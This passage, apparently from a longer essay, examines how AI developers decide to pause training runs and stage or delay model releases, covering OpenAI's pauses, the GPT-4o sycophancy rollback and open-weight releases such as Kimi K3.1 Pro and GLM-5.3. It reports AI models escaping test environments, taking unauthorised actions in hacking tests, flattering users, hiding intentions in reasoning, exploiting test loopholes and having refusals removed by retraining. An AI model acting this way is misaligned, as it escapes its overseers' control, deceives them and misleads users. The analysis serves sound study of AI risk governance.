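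The cost of a pause is harder to estimate because OpenAI hasn't said how many chips stood idle. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on research computing, and a pause leaves a tenth of that computing unused for two weeks. The idle chips would cost about $77 million, roughly the estimated computing cost of Meta's abandoned Behemoth run. The company would lose less if it could give the chips other work, but it might lose much more if the delay let a competitor release a better model first.

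A pause doesn't usually waste the training already done, however. Engineers can save a checkpoint and continue from it two weeks later. Someone who couldn't bear to write off past spending would therefore have little reason to resist a pause, and it says little about whether a company can abandon a faulty run. OpenAI's decisions differ a good deal in this respect:

| Decision | Had the work begun? | What happened to earlier work |
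|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the long-running model from staff | Yes | OpenAI kept the model and improved it |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Yes | OpenAI apparently kept it |
| Hold back the largest planned run | No | OpenAI had only preparation to lose |
| End the run involved in the September escape | Yes | OpenAI gave up the run and planned a new one |

Holding back the largest run is evidence of caution, because OpenAI had no half-trained model to protect. The company gave up time, and perhaps the use of chips it had set aside, for the chance to learn from cheaper runs, and the value of keeping its options open can justify that trade.

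Of these cases, the September run is the best evidence that a developer can abandon a project despite the money already spent on it. OpenAI said it would not resume the run, and would start a new one with additional measures to make the model behave as intended. 千龙网 reports that the company did this even though the existing training already penalised such escapes. But OpenAI hasn't said how much of the run was complete. The decision is much more impressive if the run was nearly finished than if it was only a few days old, when starting again would have cost little.

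OpenAI may also have expected little benefit from continuing to train the model. Customers and regulators would have asked hard questions about a product that had escaped during training, and the new run would include improvements the company wanted anyway. A manager who ignored sunk costs could have made the same decision for purely commercial reasons.

OpenAI kept its public products running throughout the September pause. Stopping them would have interrupted service to customers and reduced revenue, so cost may have influenced what it chose to stop. There was also a good safety reason to treat the unreleased models differently, because they were more capable and had not been through all the safety training and checks that OpenAI requires before a release.

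### Deciding before the money is spent

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

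Requiring the argument early can change the decision, even if the fault and the company's priorities stay the same. As with SmolLM3, a fault worth correcting early may not be worth correcting near the end of a run. If the company finds the fault before the run begins, it only has to repeat some small experiments.

Requiring written approval for each stage also means that a training run stops unless someone makes the case for continuing, whereas normally it would continue by default. This should help against escalation, because a team that doesn't want to face bad news can no longer keep the run going by putting off the discussion.

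A review midway through a training run is less helpful than one at the beginning because the company has already spent more by then. If it reviews the run after each tenth of the training, stopping at the ninth review would still waste nine tenths of the work. The earliest reviews therefore need to be the most demanding, although the company knows least then about the model it will produce.

OpenAI's tests of the long-running model before staff used it missed the behaviour that led to the pause, and the company found it only by letting people use the model. A safety case written before training would depend on even less direct evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complicated behaviour appears at each level of capability.

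Some of the evidence may also be misleading. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including work at Anthropic, that found a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic had also intended to protect its models' reasoning from training, but failed to do so for several models in a row.

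On 18 November OpenAI published a broader set of rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

The review before staff use happens after most of the cost of training has been incurred, but it can still prevent some of the harm. Staff can give a model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk. If OpenAI reviewed models only before public release, a dangerous one could work inside the company for months before its review.

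Who decides whether to stop a training run may matter as much as when they decide. Guenzel's study of mergers suggests that the person who approved an investment is the slowest to give it up. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, can examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the board oversees the process. But the *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders reject the group's recommendations. The people who decided to pay for a run may therefore also make the final decision on whether to stop it.

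The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* questions whether the slowdown will hold under commercial pressure. It notes that OpenAI had already tightened its controls in June, when its models came close to the top level for biological risk, so the framework had affected the company's behaviour at least once. It also says that OpenAI had deliberately lowered some safeguards for the tests from which its models escaped. Better containment during tests might therefore have prevented more harm than a pause in training.

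### Anthropic's case for carrying on

When OpenAI announced its measures in August, Anthropic's position was that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, Axios reported. This could be a sound reason to continue, because if a company already has the protection its rival stopped to build, it would lose time and gain little by stopping.

But Anthropic's models had escaped from tests too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models during hacking tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts make it hard to argue that Anthropic's safeguards had solved the problem. They don't show which model is more dangerous, because they also depend on how many tests each model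 took and how hard those tests were.

Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and disclosed three escapes, about one in 47,000, according to 千龙网. That rate is low, and the escapes followed a network settings mistake at an outside testing partner. Anthropic could reasonably argue that pausing its own training would not have prevented them. A critic could reply that a safeguard should work even when someone else makes a mistake, and that one escape can do a lot of damage even if escapes are rare.

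The companies may have behaved more similarly than their statements suggest. 千龙网 also reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments, and paused non-essential training. It gives no source for the pause, so the evidence for it is weak. If the report is accurate, Anthropic adopted a limited version of the measure it had considered unnecessary in August.

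Critics thought neither company had done enough. TechSpot reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, so it would lose business if they took his advice. But his standard would be hard to apply, because labs often have to run a model to discover that they can't control it.

### Other reasons to pause

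OpenAI might have paused to protect itself rather than to prevent harm to others. The July escape also compromised some of its own research systems, and almost any company would shut down part of its network after a breach. Self-protection could explain the immediate halt in July. It explains less well why OpenAI held back the largest run while researchers gathered evidence about a model's behaviour, since repairing the network wouldn't require that evidence.

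Publicity is another possible cause. The Hugging Face incident involved another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its measures were simply a reaction to the breach, and said they were part of a wider tightening of standards as models improve. The dates only partly support OpenAI's account. The two-week pause began in late July, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August, so the breach probably prompted the pause. The conclusion about Astra better explains why many jobs remained on hold afterwards.

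Public pressure explains the other two pauses less well. OpenAI withdrew the long-running model and later restored some staff's access before announcing either decision, though it gave up little by withdrawing one model from a few people. In September, by its own account, it paused on the day of the escape and disclosed the incident five days later. It may still have expected outsiders to find out. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research group, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

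Regulators also gave OpenAI reasons to be careful. In June the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from the market, so OpenAI knew that a failure could lead to the loss of a product. The Hugging Face incident led to a Senate investigation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law, covers some internal uses in which a model might get round human oversight. None of this amounts to an order to pause, but it made continuing riskier for the company. OpenAI had written the rule on critical models itself, before any of these incidents.

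These explanations are difficult to separate because most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July incident, but these can't easily establish why managers chose to stop. OpenAI's admissions that its tests missed dangerous behaviour and that its shutdown failed are fairly credible, since they make the company look worse. But its statement about "great cost" makes it look responsible, and readers have no accounts to check it against.

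Some of OpenAI's disclosures also came late. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government website in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. If OpenAI noticed other warning signs and chose to continue, it may never have disclosed them. Anthropic and other developers may also have paused work without announcing it, so OpenAI's longer public record of pauses doesn't prove that it stops more often.

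Competition should have discouraged OpenAI from pausing, at least in August, when Anthropic was arguing that it did not need to pause. That pressure may have eased by late September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safeguards could catch up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. If both companies slow down, each loses less ground. But this kind of cooperation carries legal risk, since their agreement had already helped to provoke an antitrust lawsuit.

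At the end of November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept shared limits and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a lab which holds back alone can fall behind, and its description of its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. That disadvantage is plausible, but OpenAI had a reason to emphasise it, because it strengthens the case for rules that would slow its rivals too.

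## Public release: staged access, rollback and open weights

OpenAI could pause work on its unreleased models without interrupting any customers. A company can still change or withdraw a public model that it hosts itself, but not one whose weights it has published. If that difference makes developers more careful, we would expect them to test more thoroughly before publishing weights than before releasing a hosted model.

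Even a hosted model can have effects that last after it is withdrawn, because users may have acted on its answers and rivals may have copied some of its abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of collecting millions of answers from its Claude models to train their own. If the accusation is correct, withdrawing Claude would not have removed what the companies' models had learned from it.

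### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that mostly looked at what a malicious user could do with the model. Experienced staff also talked to it. Then a small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and how they used it. The automated test results were good and the users liked the model, but some of the experienced staff said its behaviour felt slightly off.

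OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), although staff had discussed the risk for some time. It had to weigh a few testers' unfavourable impressions against favourable metrics, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a small staged rollout, but it was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, so the model was learning to do well on roughly the measure that OpenAI used to check it. A much larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the update.

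OpenAI had tested many adjustments separately and then combined them. It thinks the sycophancy came from several changes acting together, though each had looked beneficial by itself. Hugging Face's method of adding each successful change to the baseline before testing the next might have shown when the sycophancy began, but only if someone had been measuring it.

OpenAI released the update and rolled it back quickly. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

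A rollback could not help anyone who had already quit a job because ChatGPT encouraged it, but a slower rollout would probably have reduced the harm. If OpenAI had paused the rollout at 5% of users for the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have had the new version, which should have been enough for complaints to reach the company.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. Like Intel after the Pentium flaw, it added checks for the fault that had just embarrassed it. Both companies could have looked for the fault earlier, so the consequences of a failure seem to influence developers much more once they have experienced them.

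Users can also make it hard for a company to keep a model withdrawn. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people complained. A company may therefore keep an old model running to satisfy its users, regardless of what it spent on training.

### From months of testing to days

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its new models. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but some testers of the newer model o3 had less than a week. One person who worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and was confident in its methods.

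Both accounts could be accurate. A computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, so a week of testing in 2025 may have covered more prepared questions than a month in 2022. Automation helps less when nobody yet knows what to ask. If people needed two months to stumble on an ability in GPT-4, a week of faster testing might not have found it.

The change also resembles what happened at Firefox when releases became more frequent and easier to correct. But Firefox users mostly risked a crash, while a new version of a model can't undo the harm if the previous one helped someone plan an attack.

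Companies rarely publish how long testers had, so there is no comparable figure for 2026. The closest evidence is the time between release stages. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely for six weeks before outside partners received it. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3. The British and American government institutes that test AI models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) published their results on Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after it launched. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on one set of 41 tasks.

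More time for testing would not solve every problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass a long test as easily as a short one. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

### OpenAI delays its open-weight model

On 11 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2, planned for the following week, so that the company could run more safety tests. He said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The model, gpt-oss, came out on 5 August, about three weeks late.

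Before the release of gpt-oss, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imitated an attacker by training the larger version of the model to be dangerous. They gave it a web browser and used reinforcement learning to improve its answers on biological threats. They also trained it on hacking competitions in which the player has to break into a system. They then compared the result with other models.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. The altered model was only slightly better at biology than some other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

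Testing whether a model's refusals survive retraining is essential for open weights, because refusals learned in training are easy to remove. A hosted model seldom needs this test, since its users can't retrain it freely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which retraining on a handful of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. The aligned model can write those examples itself.

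The test can't rule out later attacks, because released weights can't be recalled. Wallace and colleagues used the training methods and tools of 2025, but an attacker can download the model and apply the methods of 2028. When a company hosts a model, the results of its safety tests have to stay valid only until the company next changes the model or its safeguards.

On 17 July, during the delay, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted system that could browse the web and carry out tasks. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the agent as having "high" biological capability and added safeguards. It therefore released the more dangerous system on schedule while holding back the weaker open-weight model. This fits the caution hypothesis well, because the company, the month and the kinds of danger were the same, but only the open-weight release was irreversible.

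Other motives may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI had just rolled back a GPT-4o update and had little experience publishing weights. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model, on the day Altman announced the delay, and an extra three weeks could have helped OpenAI make its own model more competitive.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing training data

Moonshot took a different precaution in October 2026, changing what its model had learned before anyone could download it. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Kimi K3 with much more training, and its hacking ability grew as that training increased (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general training text and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

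Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores, all of which come from Moonshot:

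| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and they matter even less to an attacker who can keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, a score of 90.5% within three attempts would mean a success rate of about 54% per attempt, and a score of 81% would mean about 43%. The attacker would need roughly a quarter more attempts, and each takes only some computing time.

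Removing knowledge from a model should last longer than teaching it to refuse. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. But the studies they cite filtered the text used in the first and longest stage of training. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which had already been through that stage, so the model probably retained some of the relevant knowledge.

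Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro can also add security tasks back. The 90.5% score may therefore be a better guide than the 81% to what the published weights make possible. K3.1 Pro is weaker than DeepSeek's open model as released, but could be stronger after an attacker has retrained it. Retraining might improve DeepSeek's model too.

Moonshot defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro doesn't extend what AI can do in hacking, since it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help defenders, for example in checking old programs that nobody reviews for security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an outside test, broadly supports the first claim. It reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, in three simulated networks. However, K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight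 model to reach that level, so its release gave attackers a more capable model to download than they had before.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that the hosted model was available immediately and that the weights would follow by 4 November, 12 days later. In principle, outsiders could look for dangers during that time, while Moonshot could still decide not to release the weights. Moonshot would also be the only company selling access to the model until then, so it could have delayed the weights for commercial reasons alone.

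### Open-weight developers who took less care

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 is the clearest case of irreversibility failing to make a developer careful. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from trying to develop attacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot still published the weights, according to TechInformed.

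The decision was not necessarily reckless. K3 was well behind the best closed models. It never achieved full control of a program in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The weak safeguards also mattered less than they would in a hosted model, because an attacker could have removed stronger ones.

But a test before an irreversible step is valuable only if some result would change the decision. Moonshot hasn't said what result would have led it to keep the weights private. If no plausible result would have done so, the waiting period had no option value, even though two governments used it to run a test.

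Moonshot took more care with K3.1 Pro than with K3, although publishing K3 had been equally irreversible. The new model solved more than twice as many hacking tasks, and Moonshot was under more scrutiny. Constantin notes that K3 had escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers, and that the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. As in the CrowdStrike case, a company's care seems to depend on how much harm it expects from a failure, not just on whether it can take the release back.

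*GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of its model of the same name, reports that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai therefore held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, says that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

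| Open-weight model | Precaution before publishing the weights | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Tested a version trained to be dangerous | About 3 weeks beyond the planned date |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026 | Offered the hosted model first, which governments tested | 11 days planned |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Let selected security organisations test it, and added safeguards | 14 days |
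| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Removed hacking material from later training | 12 days planned |

Z.ai added protections to GLM-5.3 in two weeks, but the systems that screened risky requests and monitored the model's work ran only on its own service. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without these systems and can also train it to stop refusing requests. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's hardware requirements brutal. Those requirements may slow casual misuse more than any of the safeguards, but they won't stop a criminal group that can rent servers.

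Landolt and colleagues estimate that defenders need ten weeks on average to ship a patch, and the precautions in this list are all modest by comparison. An open-weight developer has little reason to wait longer, since other people would bear most of the harm and the developer may never learn which model an attacker used.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can reduce the risk of an irreversible release by splitting it into stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. In February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

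Each of these steps was irreversible but added only limited ability to what people could already download. Between releases, OpenAI could look for misuse and let outside researchers study the larger versions. When it released the last version, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also had a program that could recognise most of the text generated by the largest version.

GPT-2 also shows two limits of staged release. First, a small model can't reveal the dangers of abilities that only a larger one has, so the early stages might have gone well even if the last had been harmful. Second, the delay protected people only until someone else built an equivalent model. In August 2019 two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI held back its version until November, but the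 delay protected very little once theirs was public.

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview differently, offering the full model from the start but limiting who could use it. It set aside 24 hours to look for signs of misbehaviour before most staff could use the model. In April it gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against misuse.

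| Stage | Length | What it could teach | What it was likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before staff use | 24 hours | Whether the model misbehaves often or obviously | Rare misbehaviour, or any that needs long tasks |
| Staff use, from 24 February | 6 weeks | How it acts during real work | How hostile users would treat it |
| Selected organisations, from April | About 9 weeks | How well it finds and repairs flaws in real software | Whether attackers could get round public safeguards |
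| Public release of Fable 5, from 9 June | Open-ended | Which safeguards fail under attack | Little, but some harm may come first |

A short review is weak evidence about rare events. If a model does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, a review of 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Staff who give the model 100,000 tasks will almost certainly see one. Staff use revealed Mythos Preview's destructive shortcuts while Anthropic could still change the model's training. But the training fault that exposed the model's reasoning to the reward code would not have become obvious through any amount of ordinary use.

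The organisations that received the model in April wanted to protect their own software, so they had little reason to attack the model's safeguards. The bypass technique that led to the government's order became known within three days of Fable 5's public release in June. Anthropic could have learned more by paying skilled outsiders to attack the public version before release, though even a large team would have been far smaller than the public.

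The defenders' head start was about nine weeks, much shorter than the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues calculated as best for Mythos Preview. But attackers didn't get the full benefit of the new model in June, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked at least some of what they wanted. The head start shrank further when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out. AISI estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A closed developer can't extend a head start beyond the date when a rival publishes a similar model, however it stages its own release.

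Mythos Preview is also evidence against the idea that developers take more care over releases they can't reverse. Anthropic hosted the model and could withdraw it at any time, yet it spent far longer on the release than Z.ai or Moonshot spent on releasing weights they could never recall. Anthropic was probably concerned that the model might do permanent harm before it could be withdrawn. For example, withdrawing it would not return data stolen with its help.

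### What release frameworks require

Written rules could make a company's caution depend less on how worried its managers are. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures are still voluntary. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models should test them, try to break their safeguards and report serious incidents, including when the weights are open.

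Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare such practices with established safety standards. Under these standards, before testing a product, an organisation writes down what the product is for, how people might foreseeably misuse it, and how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't systematically list the possible misuses of their AI systems, and that AI developers' practices often conflict with the standards or even undermine them.

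The GPT-4o update shows why the order matters. OpenAI's checks before release focused on malicious users. If it had started by listing how people used ChatGPT, it might have noticed how many were asking for personal advice, and written a test for flattery before the release. Because it had not set a limit in advance, OpenAI had to weigh a tester's complaint that the model felt wrong against data showing that people liked it.

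Competition can weaken a safety framework even when a company follows it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the decision. The rule makes some sense, since holding back a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if several companies adopted it, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them.

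Tse and colleagues published a framework specifically for open-weight models in November 2026. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, which publishes such models. The framework sorts models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and can be published, if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its safeguards. A developer should release a yellow-zone model in stages or give access only to approved users, and should keep a red-zone model private until it has reduced the risk.

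The framework recommends that, before release, developers attack the model by retraining and editing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and give auditors full access to the weights. Ordinary testing of a hosted model may leave out both steps. It also recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones, because a hosted model's developer can still monitor users and block them. These recommendations turn the caution hypothesis into a rule that developers should test more when they can't reverse a release.

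The framework sets no ability threshold above which a model shouldn't be released openly. It recommends an overall judgement based on the model's abilities, who might misuse it, where people will use it, and how well society could cope. That is reasonable given how little anyone knows, but two developers could apply the framework in good faith and put the same model in different zones. Moonshot's comparison of K3.1 Pro with and without the security data comes close to the recommended worst-case test, but it didn't involve attacking the finished model, and Moonshot ran it alone.

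Under the framework, developers should also consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. If each developer compares its model with the last one released, every step may look acceptable while the total risk can rise steadily. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can develop an attack, GLM-5.2 scored 24% and was the strongest open model at hacking in June 2026. Kimi K3 reached 32% in July and GLM-5.3 reached 54% in August, by Z.ai's own measurement, so scores more than doubled in about two months. Tse and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend, but no single company is responsible for the total risk.

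They leave out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because they find no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it. This seems premature. OpenAI could shut down the research model that escaped in September, but nobody could shut down every copy of Kimi K3, which has also escaped from a test environment. The lack of evidence may just reflect how recently open models became capable of escaping.

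Nor have governments settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model and uses it to cause harm.
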